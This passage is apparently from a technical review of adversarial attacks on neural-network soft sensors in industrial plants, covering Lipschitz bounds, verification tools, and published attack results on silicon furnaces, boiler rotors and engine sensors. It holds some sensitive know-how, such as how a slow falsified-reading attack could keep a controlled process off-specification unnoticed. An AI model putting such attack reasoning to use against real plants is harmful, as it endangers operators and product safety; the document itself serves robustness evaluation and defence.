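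The quickest way to limit *K* is to treat each layer separately. A weight matrix can lengthen a change by at most its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, and φ can lengthen it by at most its steepest slope. If that slope is 1, multiplying the layers' limits gives

$$K\le\lVert w\rVert_2\,\lVert W_L\rVert_2\cdots\lVert W_1\rVert_2$$

In the example, the first layer's spectral norm is 2 and the output weights (1, −1) have length 1.41, so their product is 2.83, twice the true constant. The first layer amplifies a change most when it raises both hidden units equally, but the output weights subtract one unit from the other, so equal rises cancel. The product bound is too large because it is calculated as if the worst change for one layer were also the worst for the next.

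The bound also leaves out the offsets. If the −1 in the example became 0, the two units would always cancel and the true constant would be zero, but the bound would remain 2.83. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this gap can grow in proportion to the number of hidden units, and that rescaling can make the bound arbitrarily large. Dividing a ReLU unit's incoming weights and offset by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weight by 1,000 leaves every estimate the same. Doing this to the first unit in the example raises the bound from 2.83 to 1,414.

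These errors multiply with depth. Kuang and colleagues cite published networks for which the bound was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰. Luo and colleagues estimate that the bound is too large by a factor of π per hidden layer, or 306 for five layers, in an idealised, very wide network where the directions each layer stretches most are random and independent. Real layers are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. Luo and colleagues also point out that earlier work gave the sigmoid function a maximum slope of 1, when it is 1/4. Over five sigmoid layers, that mistake alone inflates the bound by a factor of 1,024.

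### What engineers can compute now

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, but many soft sensors are small enough to attempt it. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) splits the input space into regions, bounds the gradient in each, and discards regions that cannot contain the maximum. The test networks had 9 to 13 inputs, about as many as a typical soft sensor, although none modelled a plant. The table gives L2 constants for three ReLU networks. The semidefinite bound comes from a convex optimisation that considers consecutive layers together.

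| Data | Inputs | Hidden units | Product bound | Semidefinite bound | Exact constant | Time for exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone (shellfish) | 9 | 16, 16 | 14.27 | 11.22 | 11.21 | 21 seconds |
| Wine quality | 11 | 12, 12 | 5.86 | 1.84 | 1.74 | 37 seconds |
| Bike sharing | 13 | 20, 16, 8 | 30,848 | no valid result | 10,802 | 10.9 hours |

The constants depend on how the inputs and outputs are scaled, so they can be compared only within a row. The product bound was between 1.3 and 3.4 times the exact value, which makes it a usable limit for a shallow soft sensor. The exact method scales less well. It did not finish within 12 hours on a wine network with two layers of 24 ReLU units, whereas the silicon-crystal soft sensor that Guo and colleagues attacked has 170 hidden units.

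An engineer usually needs a limit only for readings near the current ones, which is much easier to compute. For a version of the larger wine network that sorts pairs of values instead of setting negatives to zero, the global constant was 4.23 and took six minutes to compute. The local constant, covering inputs that each lie within 0.1 of the origin, was 3.32 and took five seconds. A budget of 0.05 on each of eleven inputs allows a perturbation of length up to 0.166, so using the local constant lowers the guaranteed limit on the shift in the estimate at the origin from 0.70 to 0.55. For deeper networks, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes guaranteed local bounds in computing time that grows only linearly with depth. As the region shrinks, these bounds approach the exact gradient norm at its centre.

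Verification software can bound the estimate directly, without using the Lipschitz constant. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual approach. The verifier finds every ReLU unit that could be either active or inactive within the perturbation budget and bounds its response between two straight lines. This gives guaranteed limits on the network's output. If the limits are too wide, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, much like the method for Gaussian processes.

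Sampling the gradient at many points takes less computation but gives only a lower bound on the constant. Splittgerber evaluated the gradient at five million grid points. On the smaller wine network, this took under three seconds and gave a bound of 1.68, or 96% of the exact constant. On the larger network that sorts pairs of values, the bound was only 1.63, compared with an exact constant of 4.23.

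### Weights that training never changes

The readings enter a network through the product W₁x. For each training sample, gradient descent changes the first-layer weights by

$$\Delta W_1=-\eta\,e_i\,x_i^{\top}$$

where η is the step size and the vector $e_i$ holds the derivative of the loss with respect to each hidden unit's input. Every row of this change is a multiple of the reading $x_i$. If a direction *v* is at right angles to all the training readings, then $x_i^{\top}v=0$, and W₁v keeps its starting value throughout training.

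That starting value has to be random, because hidden units that start out identical receive identical updates and stay identical. If two thermometers always agree in the training data, training determines how the network responds to their sum, but its response to their difference comes from the random start. A PLS regression vector has no such random component, since it is a combination of the training readings. A linear model trained by gradient descent from random coefficients would have one, so it is caused by the random start, not the nonlinearity.

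Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, turn this into a theorem. Their network has *d* inputs and one hidden layer of *m* ReLU units without offsets. The first-layer weights start as independent normal values with variance 1/d. The output weights are ±1/√m and stay fixed, so training changes only the first layer. The training readings lie in a linear subspace that leaves ℓ directions unused. Then at any reading in the subspace that activates *k* units, the part of the input gradient at right angles to the subspace satisfies

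$$\lVert\nabla f_{\perp}\rVert_2\ge\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}\quad\text{with probability at least } 1-e^{-\ell/16}$$

Melamed and colleagues assume binary labels and a classification loss, but their proof relies only on the unused weights keeping their initial values. *Novelty geometry, plasticity locus, and interference in hierarchical neural networks* (2026) proves that they do so for any loss and any layers after the first weight matrix. The bound therefore also holds for a soft sensor trained on squared error, if the other assumptions are met. In deeper networks, or if training also changes the output weights, the unused weights remain in the first layer, but later layers can amplify or suppress their effect.

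The guarantee is weak when the network has few inputs. With eight inputs, six unused directions and half the units active, the theorem guarantees only a 31% probability that the gradient is at least 0.43. A direct calculation under the same assumptions gives a probability of 81% and a typical gradient size of about 0.6. Under the theorem's formula, reaching 95% requires 48 unused directions.

If half the units are active and the unused directions involve all inputs about equally, the leftover gradient has an L1 norm of roughly 0.56√ℓ. For the polypropylene grade with 13 operating variables, this gives 1.9 if the eleven minor directions are treated as entirely unused. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.05 could then shift the estimate by up to another 0.09 standard deviations, or about 0.02 g/10 min of melt index, beyond whatever shift the data subspace already allows. This additional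 shift is a tenth of the laboratory's repeatability limit.

In a second theorem, Melamed and colleagues prove that a small move outside the subspace can flip a classifier's label, and that the same direction works for every reading. But the theorem requires more than 3,600 unused directions even for a network with ten hidden units, so it does not apply to ordinary soft sensors.

### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

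The leftover gradient is proportional to the size of the starting weights. Melamed and colleagues tested this on three-layer classifiers, using synthetic data and images of handwritten digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the networks harder to attack, both outside the data subspace and with unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

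Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also removes the leftovers. With decay strength λ, the unused weights after *T* steps are exactly

$$W_1^{(T)}v=(1-\eta\lambda)^{T}\,W_1^{(0)}v$$

The effect depends on how long training lasts. After 10,000 steps of size 0.01, weight decay of strength 0.001 leaves 90% of the starting value, 0.01 leaves 37%, and 0.1 leaves almost nothing. Early stopping reduces the number of steps, so a modeller who combines it with mild weight decay may get very little of this protection.

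These formulas describe plain gradient descent. Adam, a popular alternative, divides each weight's update by a running measure of that weight's gradient, so the update may not be a combination of the training readings. For example, if all readings lie along (1, 2), Adam's first step moves both weights by equal amounts. This changes the response in the unused direction (2, −1) and may make the leftover larger or smaller.

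### When noise fills the unused directions

Instrument noise gives real readings some variation in every direction, so training does eventually change all the weights. The question is how quickly, and towards what. In a linear model trained on squared error, the coefficient in a direction with variance *s* moves from its starting value towards the OLS value:

$$b^{(t)}=(1-\eta s)^t\,b^{(0)}+\big(1-(1-\eta s)^t\big)\,b_{\text{OLS}}$$

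The direction with the largest variance limits the step size, so the model learns slowly along directions with little variance. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) proves similar results for logistic regression and two-layer linear networks.

The two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9999 are an extreme case. The variance is 2 along their sum direction and 0.0001 along their difference direction. The table shows how the coefficients change from a typical random start, with a step size of 0.5 and an OLS solution of (3, −2).

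| Training steps | Share of random start left in the difference | Coefficients | Worst-case shift for ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 95% | (1.10, −0.10) | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 61% | (1.79, −0.79) | 0.129 |
| 100,000 | 1% | (2.99, −1.99) | 0.249 |

The damage here comes from fitting laboratory error, and the random start adds almost none. Early stopping limits this fitting, much as using few latent variables does in PLS.

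For classification, by contrast, Haldar and colleagues found that longer training made their networks more robust. In their setting, the low-variance direction carries information that separates the two classes, and a classifier stopped early doesn't learn to use it. However, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that training image classifiers after the training loss had reached its minimum could improve test accuracy but severely damaged robustness. For a soft sensor with a hundred laboratory samples and several nearly redundant instruments, fitting noise seems a greater danger than stopping too early.

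Some collinear plants are less extreme than the two thermometers. In the polypropylene study, if the variables were autoscaled, the two main directions had about 34 times the average variance of the other eleven. Training with a step size suited to the main directions would remove 95% of a typical random start in the other directions within about 100 steps. What remains of the random start therefore matters mainly when instruments are near-duplicates.

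Adding fresh random noise to the inputs during training also helps. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that this amounts to Tikhonov regularisation, the penalty used in ridge regression. For the thermometers, with noise of standard deviation 0.05, the coefficient in the difference direction would converge to 4% of its OLS value. The noise already in the plant's records does not have this effect, because it is the same on every pass and the network can fit it.

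The ordinary network that Bortolussi and colleagues trained kept a sizeable leftover gradient, but its two inputs were always equal, so the unused direction contained no noise.

### The number of inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a single unit to explain why networks with more inputs tend to be more sensitive. The weights of a unit with *d* inputs are usually initialised at a typical size of 1/√d, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. Under an L-infinity attack, all *d* contributions add up, so the largest possible shift in the unit's output is proportional to d × 1/√d = √d. They prove the same growth for most common feedforward architectures before training. In their experiments, the growth persisted after training but weakened and eventually disappeared as regularisation increased.

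√d is 388 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, but only 2.8 for eight plant readings and 6 for 36. A result that depends on hundreds of thousands of small changes adding up therefore has little bearing on a soft sensor. √d compares networks with different numbers of inputs. It does not measure how much worse a network is than PLS on the same inputs, and a linear model with random coefficients of the same typical size would show the same growth.

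Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradient norms were much larger on test images than on training images, which may matter more for plants with few laboratory samples. They suggest that, away from the training data, networks may return to gradients similar to those they had before training. Testing a soft sensor only with attacks on its training samples could therefore make it look more robust than it is.

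### Time windows and recurrent models

Many processes respond slowly, so some soft sensors use a window of past readings. Taking 30 readings from each of eight instruments gives 240 inputs instead of 8, which raises √d from 2.8 to 15.5. Readings taken a few seconds apart are also nearly identical, so the windowed inputs barely vary in many directions. Windowed networks therefore come closest to the conditions under which theory predicts extra sensitivity.

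A model that averages 30 readings from one instrument has a worst-case shift of ε, the same as one that averages several thermometers, so more inputs do not always mean a larger shift. The attacker also cannot choose a separate perturbation for each window, because a false reading stays in the window and affects later estimates.

In a linear model with a coefficient of 3 on the current reading and −2 on the previous one, alternately raising and lowering successive readings by ε shifts the estimate by 5ε in alternating directions. A constant offset of ε shifts it by only ε, but always in the same direction. Over a long attack on any linear windowed model, each instrument's average contribution to the shift in the estimate equals the sum of its coefficients times its average offset. An attacker trying to hide off-specification product for hours therefore gains little from coefficients that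 cancel each other over time.

Neural networks do not have this protection. A ReLU unit that computes max(0, xₜ − xₜ₋₁) outputs zero for a steady reading, with or without a constant offset. If the attacker alternates the reading up and down by ε, the output alternates between 2ε and 0, averaging ε. The nonlinearity turns an oscillation that could pass for instrument noise into a sustained increase in the average output.

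**Recurrent networks** carry information forward in a hidden state instead of storing a window:

$$h_t=\varphi(Wx_t+Uh_{t-1}+c),\qquad f_t=w^{\top}h_t$$

If the slope of φ is at most 1, the gradient with respect to a reading from *k* steps ago has a norm of at most ‖w‖₂‖U‖₂ᵏ‖W‖₂. When ‖U‖₂ is below 1, the sum of these bounds over all past readings is 1/(1 − ‖U‖₂) times the bound for the latest reading, which is 2 times when ‖U‖₂ is 0.5 and 10 times when it is 0.9. When ‖U‖₂ is 1 or more, the summed bound keeps growing with the length of the attack, although the true shift may not. The network uses the same input weights *W* at every time step, so leftover randomness in *W* can involve only combinations of the eight instruments, not all 240 values in a window.

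Transformer models compare readings across time using dot-product self-attention. Luo and colleagues report that this operation generally has no finite global Lipschitz constant, because its sensitivity grows with the size of the inputs. A plant's readings stay within a limited range, so a local constant exists, but the known bounds on it grow with sequence length.

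## Experiments on neural network soft sensors

Researchers have published at least six studies of attacks on deep soft sensors for industrial processes since 2022. Where they report figures, small changes to the readings had effects ranging from an 8% increase in average error to an error more than nine times as large. Most of these attacks steer the estimate towards a believable false value and rely on a substitute network, so they probably don't produce the largest possible shift in the real network's estimate. A seventh study calculated that maximum for a sensor that estimates fuel injection in an engine. Readings that were off by at most 1% could raise the network's mean relative error from 6.6% to 45.6%.

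### Attacks that aim for a believable estimate

Kong and Ge tested their direct output attack on a soft sensor for ammonia synthesis. The attack pushes the sensor's estimate up or down without using a laboratory value. The abstract of *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors* doesn't give the perturbation budget or any error figures. Guo and colleagues later ran the same attack on two other processes and published the results.

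A large shift in the estimate can reveal an attack, because operators know roughly what value to expect and some plants have a physical model of the process to compare the estimate with. Several later studies therefore added the second goal of making the false estimate look like a value the process could produce.

Chen, Zhu and He (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Neural Network-Based Industrial Soft Sensors*, proposed a "mirror output attack" and a "translation mirror output attack". The names suggest that the false estimates mirror the genuine ones. Under a reflection about 2.0, a genuine estimate of 2.3 would become 1.7, and an estimate of 2.0 would not change. The size of the shift would then depend on how far the genuine estimate was from 2.0, so it would be a poor measure of how far the attacker could have pushed the estimate.

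Guo, Liu and Liu (2024), in *When Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors Encounter Reliability Challenges*, used a physical model's estimate to guide the attack. Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Industrial Soft Sensors: Multi-target attacks based on diffusion models*, used models that generate data by removing noise step by step. The catalogue entries for these articles and for Chen and colleagues' article contain no error figures, so the figures for industrial processes come from two studies by Guo and colleagues.

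### Silicon crystal growth

Manufacturers grow silicon crystals by slowly pulling them out of molten silicon. The ratio of the pulling speed *V* to the temperature gradient *G* at the growing surface affects how many defects form, and hardware sensors do not measure this ratio reliably in a hot furnace. Guo and colleagues estimate *V*/*G* from eight inputs: the crystal's diameter, the heater power, the rising and rotation speeds of the crystal and the crucible, and the temperatures of the heating element and the melt surface. They trained a network with five hidden layers on 10,000 samples and tested the attacks on 200.

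They assumed a transfer attack from a substitute network with three hidden layers, 3,201 parameters and nearly the same accuracy as the target network. Their attack, HGAA, takes twenty steps and changes each input by at most 0.05 of its range. It averages each gradient with earlier ones, which should keep the attack from overfitting to the substitute.

The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) of the undefended network. The last column gives bounds on the average size of the shift in its estimates. If the clean and attacked MAEs cover the same samples, this average is at least the rise in MAE and at most the sum of the two MAEs.

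| Attack | MAE | Average estimate shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0012 | |
| HGAA, guided by a physical model, with averaged gradients | 0.0031 | 0.0019 to 0.0043 |
| RNAA | 0.0032 | 0.0020 to 0.0044 |
| KGAA, guided by a physical model | 0.0041 | 0.0029 to 0.0053 |
| IDAO, Kong and Ge's direct output attack | 0.0114 | 0.0102 to 0.0126 |

The direct attack shifted the estimate at least 1.9 times as far as any other attack, but Guo and colleagues consider it impractical because such a large shift is easy to notice. An attack described as stronger in this literature may therefore cause a smaller error. For example, they call HGAA more powerful than KGAA, even though it caused a smaller error, because its false estimates fluctuated less and stayed closer to the physical model's.

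The error of 0.0031 under HGAA mostly reflects the physical model's own error. After the attack, the network's estimates differed from the physical model's by only 0.0002 on average, so the physical model's average error must be between 0.0029 and 0.0033. In effect, the attack replaced the network's estimates with those of a model whose error is more than twice as large. A far more sensitive network would have ended up with about the same error, because the attack's objective is met once the estimates match the physical model's.

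KGAA also seems to have reached its target before the steps ran out. Guo and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity of successive gradients was between −0.5 and −0.1 at most steps, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. For a model with one output, the gradient of the attack's objective reverses when the estimate overshoots the target. If the network's own gradient hardly changed from step to step, these averages mean that the objective's gradient reversed for 55% to 75% of the samples each time. An attack that hovers around its target would produce such reversals, though Guo and colleagues interpret them as a sign of poor gradient estimation.

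The direct attack comes closest to testing the network's sensitivity, but the paper gives step sizes only for HGAA. If IDAO also kept within 0.05 of each input's range, the average shift of at least 0.0102 is a lower bound on the shift a white-box attacker could cause within that limit. Converting this shift into a loss of crystal quality would require the units and normal range of V/G, which neither the text nor the results table gives.

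Part of the shift would occur with any accurate soft sensor. *V* is the crystal's rising speed, so a false speed reading would change even a perfect model's estimate of V/G. A PLS model of the same furnace would also have to respond to that reading.

### The air-preheater rotor

In 2026, Guo and colleagues used four attacks against a soft sensor for the air preheater of a power station boiler. The preheater is a slowly turning rotor that carries heat from the flue gas to the incoming air. The heat bends the rotor, and the quality variable is the size of this deformation. Three of the attacks also appear in the silicon study. The fourth, KAGAN, uses a generative network and does not need the gradient of a substitute model.

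The study tests a defence that combines adversarial training with attack detection. A detector screens out the larger perturbations, and the retrained network handles the small ones, which existing detectors generally miss. The detector classified samples with at least 98.42% accuracy for every attack.

The tables of estimation error cover only the small perturbations, and neither the tables nor the abstract defines "small", so the perturbation budget behind the increases below is unknown. The larger perturbations would presumably increase the error more.

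| Attack | MAE on normal samples | MAE on small perturbations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAO | 0.0391 | 0.0421 | 8% |
| KAGAN | 0.0326 | 0.0375 | 15% |
| KGAA | 0.0341 | 0.0415 | 22% |
| HGAA | 0.0329 | 0.0446 | 36% |

The ranking is almost the reverse of the one for silicon, where IDAO was by far the most damaging and HGAA the least. The change could come from the different process and network, or from including only small perturbations in the table. If the direct attack usually produces large perturbations, this selection leaves only its weakest results.

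The clean errors also range from 0.0326 to 0.0391, although all four rows describe the same undefended network and should share one value. Either the test samples or the trained network must have changed between rows. The gap of 0.0065 is larger than the increase in error that IDAO or KAGAN caused. If the lowest clean error were the baseline for every attack, IDAO's increase would be 29% instead of 8%. If the highest were the baseline, HGAA's increase would be 14% instead of 36%, and KAGAN would appear to have improved the estimates.

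MAE can increase only slightly even when the estimates shift a lot, because the shifts partly cancel the model's errors on clean inputs. This is especially likely for attacks with a plausible target value, which often move estimates towards the true value or past it. Reporting the average estimate shift alongside the MAE would remove the ambiguity.

### What an attack on a substitute misses

A transfer attack loses strength wherever the substitute's gradient has the wrong sign. If *g* is the input gradient of the real network and the attacker moves every input by ε, the first-order shift is

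$$f(x+\delta)-f(x)\approx\varepsilon\Big(\lVert g\rVert_1-2\sum_{i\in\text{wrong}}\lvert g_i\rvert\Big)$$

where the sum covers the inputs that the attacker moved in the wrong direction. Suppose a soft sensor has eight inputs with equally large derivatives. One wrong sign reduces the shift to 75% of the white-box value and two reduce it to 50%. With four wrong signs, nothing is left.

Guo and colleagues saw evidence of such losses in their silicon paper. Their transfer attacks worked very well on the substitute network, but when they applied the same readings to the real network, the false estimates became less plausible and fluctuated much more. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy, so similar estimates on normal data evidently did not guarantee similar gradients.

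The gradients of the substitute and the real network should differ most in directions where the plant's data do not vary, because each gradient there still depends partly on the network's random initial weights. A perturbation that follows this part of the substitute's gradient is as likely to lower the real network's estimate as to raise it, so on average it does not shift the estimate.

This matters for the comparison with PLS, because leftover randomness is one of the main reasons to expect networks to be more sensitive. A transfer attack mostly tests the responses that both networks learned from the data, and an accurate PLS model would largely share those responses. The silicon furnace may well have a direction in which the training data varies little. Manufacturers usually raise the crucible in step with the crystal to keep the melt surface at a constant height, so the difference between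 the two speeds, suitably scaled, is probably almost constant.

Transfer results are still informative about a realistic attacker, who is unlikely to have a copy of the network. But the substitute in the silicon study was a favourable case for the attacker. It had the same eight inputs and the same scaling as the real network and was trained on as many samples. A real attacker would have to find out which readings the soft sensor uses and collect enough of its estimates, or of the laboratory's values, to imitate it.

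### A white-box test on an engine sensor

In *Neural Network Virtual Sensors for Fuel Injection Quantities with Provable Performance Specifications*, Wong, Schneider and colleagues attacked their own network with full knowledge of it. The network estimates how much fuel an injector delivered, using a time series from one instrument and a single reading from another. It has one hidden layer of 32 ReLU units because it has to fit on an engine controller. They trained it on 20,000 samples and tested it on 1,000.

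Their noise-based perturbation limits, 1% of the range for the time series and 0.1% for the other reading, are far stricter than the limit of 0.05 in the silicon study. They compared PGD with uniform random noise within the same limits, averaged over 1,000 draws.

They also computed the exact worst case with mixed-integer programming, a search method that rules out every alternative. The computation took 15 to 20 minutes for the whole test set, or about a second per sample. The table gives mean relative errors, grouped by the true fuel quantity as a share of the maximum.

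| Fuel quantity | Clean | Random noise | PGD | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 15.96% | 22.89% | 119.03% | 125.43% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 8.17% | 9.94% | 46.94% | 48.39% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4.52% | 5.70% | 28.15% | 28.89% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2.87% | 3.77% | 19.39% | 19.82% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 2.53% | 3.13% | 14.74% | 15.14% |
| All | 6.61% | 8.76% | 43.88% | 45.63% |

Ten PGD steps reached 96% of the exact worst-case error, so a white-box gradient attack can come close to the true maximum for a shallow network and a small budget. The result is less informative about the silicon network, which has five hidden layers and a larger budget.

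PGD shifted the estimate by about the same absolute amount across all fuel quantities, much as it would with a linear model. Multiplying each increase in relative error by the middle of its range gives shifts of roughly 0.10, 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.11 of the maximum quantity. The network looks most vulnerable at small quantities almost entirely because the error there is divided by a smaller number. A budget of 1% of the input range shifted the estimate by about 11% of the output range.

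PGD raised the overall error by 37.3 percentage points, 17 times the 2.2 points added by random noise. The two differ less in how far they moved the estimate, because random shifts partly cancel the network's existing errors, while PGD always adds to them. If the random shifts are independent of the clean errors and both are roughly bell-shaped, the square of the average error under noise equals the square of the average clean error plus the square of the average random shift, all measured by size. The average random shift is then about 0.017 of the maximum in every range, so PGD moved the estimate six to seven times as far as noise of the same size did.

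A linear model can show the same ratio. With ten equally important inputs, the worst perturbation shifts a linear estimate 6.9 times as far as uniform noise does on average. The large gap between PGD and random noise is therefore not evidence that the network's nonlinearity made it fragile. Attacking a linear model on the same data would have shown how much of the shift was specific to the network, but the researchers did not do this.

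The training method affected the results considerably. When Wong and colleagues added fresh random noise to the training inputs, the error under PGD fell to 33.38% while the clean error barely changed, at 6.79%. Training directly against a bound on the worst case lowered the PGD error to 16.40% but raised the clean error to 10.78%. Two networks with the same architecture and data can therefore differ severalfold in sensitivity, which a single figure for "neural networks" would not show.

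The researchers doubt that anyone will attack the sensor in a real engine. They use the worst case as a performance specification because a guarantee against every perturbation within the noise limits also covers the noise the instruments actually produce.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) tests four networks that stand in for a thermal-hydraulic simulation in a nuclear application. The attacks are gradient-free and alter a limited number of inputs. The largest errors were between 37.0% and 62.8%. The error on clean inputs was about 1.5%, but this is not directly comparable with the 62.8%, because it is measured from the correct answer and the 62.8% is measured from the network's own unaltered output. Attacks came near the largest errors much more often on some networks than on others. With three altered inputs, they passed an error threshold of 30% in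 94.5% of cases on one network and in 25.2% on another.

### Missing baselines and private data

The results tables for silicon and the rotor don't include random noise of the same size as the attacks. For silicon, the direct attack gives a rough estimate of the effect of such noise. If that attack kept to the budget of 0.05 and the network responds almost linearly within it, moving each input up or down by 0.05 at random would shift the estimate by at least 0.0028 on average. HGAA shifted it by between 0.0019 and 0.0043. Random errors of the same size might therefore have shifted the estimate as much as HGAA did, though the resulting estimates would have been less plausible.

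Random noise is a poor model of the faults that plants already have to handle. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) points out that real instruments rarely fail by simply adding Gaussian noise or dropping out completely, and introduces a benchmark of common instrument failures for soft sensors, with nine datasets from six domains. If a drifting thermometer shifts an estimate as far as a gradient attack does, a plant would have reason to fix its fault detection before defending against attacks.

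*A zero-shot soft sensor modeling approach using adversarial learning* (2023) trains a recurrent network on fault-free data and uses adversarial examples in place of faulty readings. It reports no significant loss of accuracy when faults later appeared in the simulated Tennessee Eastman (TE) chemical plant and a real multiphase flow process. The abstract gives no figures, but the result suggests that training against attacks can also help with ordinary faults.

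Other groups would struggle to check the attack results. Guo and colleagues offer the silicon data only on request, and Wong and colleagues point to open-source code for their bounds but not to a dataset. Simulations such as the Tennessee Eastman plant would let several groups run the same attack with the same budget and compare the shifts.

Each study that reports figures also covers only one process. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their work on silicon and plan to test their method on other cases. Such tests are necessary because, in the benchmark of instrument failures, the ranking of models by robustness changed substantially between datasets, and no single domain was enough to assess robustness fully. A result from one furnace or boiler may not even predict which of two networks is more robust on another.

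Another weakness is that the silicon and engine papers report one error figure for each network and attack, with no spread across training runs. Random starting weights can affect sensitivity, so a careful test would train the same network several times and report the spread. The shifting clean errors for the rotor show how much this variation could matter.

None of the results for silicon, the rotor or the engine include a PLS or Gaussian-process model. PLS would be easy to add, since its regression vector gives the exact worst-case shift without any attack. *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) found in a related experiment on a simulated chemical plant that neural networks tended to be more vulnerable than linear regression, but its models were used to detect anomalies, not to estimate a quality variable.

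### From recorded data to an operating plant

The experiments with published estimation errors all altered recorded data and compared the resulting estimates with known values. In an operating plant, an operator or controller acts on the estimate, which changes later readings. This feedback can make an attack easier or harder to notice.

Suppose a controller adjusts a furnace to hold the estimated V/G at its set-point, and an attacker gradually raises the estimate by 0.003. The controller lowers the real ratio until the estimate returns to the set-point, so the crystal grows at 0.003 below the intended ratio while the display shows the intended value. In an offline test, the same attack would produce a visible jump in the estimate and might be classed as easy to detect. Guo and colleagues judge their attacks partly by such jumps, so their ranking may not hold for a controlled process.

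Laboratory results can limit how long a constant attack works. Many plants correct a soft sensor by adding the latest difference between the laboratory value and the estimate, so a steady false shift of 0.2 would disappear after the next analysis. If the attacker later stopped, the estimate would be off by 0.2 in the opposite direction until the following analysis. In a polypropylene plant with two to eight hours between results, this correction does not protect the product made between analyses.

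There appears to be no public report of an attack on a soft sensor in an operating plant, but attacks on industrial systems in general are common. A survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recorded its largest single-year jump in such incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*).

Intruders often target the controllers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), US agencies warned in August that attackers were using AI to write scripts against programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run valves, pumps and motors. The warning covered manufacturing, energy, water and food production. An intruder who takes over such a controller can change the process directly and has little need for a gradient attack. The same access might let them falsify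 readings on their way to a soft sensor, so the first step of the attack that Guo and colleagues describe is realistic.

The lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. A plant that found its soft sensor reading 0.2 too high would normally suspect a drifting instrument or an outdated model, and would correct the estimate or refit the model. An attack would look the same as routine maintenance in the plant's records unless it also kept the original transmitter readings and compared them with those that reached the soft sensor.

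## Adversarial against random perturbations in similar regression tasks

The published results for the silicon furnace and the air preheater include no tests with random noise, so they don't show how much of the damage came from using the gradient. Experiments on other regression networks help fill this gap, but there are few. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviewed 61 attacks on tabular data and found that 58 targeted classification. The most useful experiments come from Gupta and colleagues, who compared their Jacobian attack with three kinds of noise on four datasets.

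### What noise of the same length should do

Suppose that noise moves *d* scaled inputs by a total length ε in a random direction. If the network is nearly linear over that distance and has input gradient *g*, the average size of the estimate shift is about

$$\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi d}}$$

A gradient attack of length ε shifts the estimate by ε‖g‖₂, which is about √(πd/2) times the mean absolute shift from a random perturbation of the same length, where d is the number of inputs. The exact ratio is 2.4 for four inputs, 3.4 for eight, 4.1 for eleven and 4.6 for fourteen.

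The gradient cancels out of this ratio, so here, as with the fuel-injection sensor, a large gap between attack and noise does not show that the model is fragile. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proved the same square-root growth for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) found that bounds of this kind accurately predicted how image networks respond to noise.

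### Four datasets

Gupta and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks to estimate a power plant's hourly electrical output from ambient conditions, red wine quality scores from laboratory measurements, the age of abalone (a shellfish) from body measurements, and flight arrival times. They autoscaled the inputs and gave the attack and the noise the same maximum L2 norm. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.1, spread evenly over the power plant's four inputs, moves each by 0.05 standard deviations.

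The table gives the average shift in the estimate at the smaller of two budgets. The noise was Gaussian, uniform or binary (a random sign for each input). The last column gives the ratio that any nearly linear model would show under noise with no preferred direction.

| Quantity estimated | Inputs | Budget | Shift from noise | Shift from attack | Ratio | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
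| Power-plant output | 4 | 0.1 | 0.0013 to 0.0014 | 0.0040 | 2.9 to 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Wine quality | 11 | 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.4 to 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Abalone age | 8 | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.36 | 12 to 18 | 3.4 |
| Flight arrival | 14 | 0.1 | 0.0026 to 0.0027 | 0.0118 | 4.4 to 4.5 | 4.6 |

The flight result almost exactly matches the formula's prediction if the network has one input for each of the 14 listed variables. The power-plant ratio is slightly higher than expected.

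The ratio for wine is too low. The attack uses a linear approximation, but the wine network has four hidden layers, so the attack probably missed larger shifts that the budget allowed.

The abalone ratio of 12 to 18 does not show that the large network, with four layers of 256 units, is fragile, because local sensitivity cancels out of the ratio whatever the network's size. Strong curvature could change the ratio, but doubling the budget doubled the shift from 0.36 to 0.72, as it would for a linear model. Encoding the animal's sex as three separate inputs would raise the expected ratio only to 3.9. More likely, the ratio is high because the noise did not use the whole budget, or because the attack and the noise weighted the inputs differently. The ratio is therefore a doubtful measure of the gradient's advantage.

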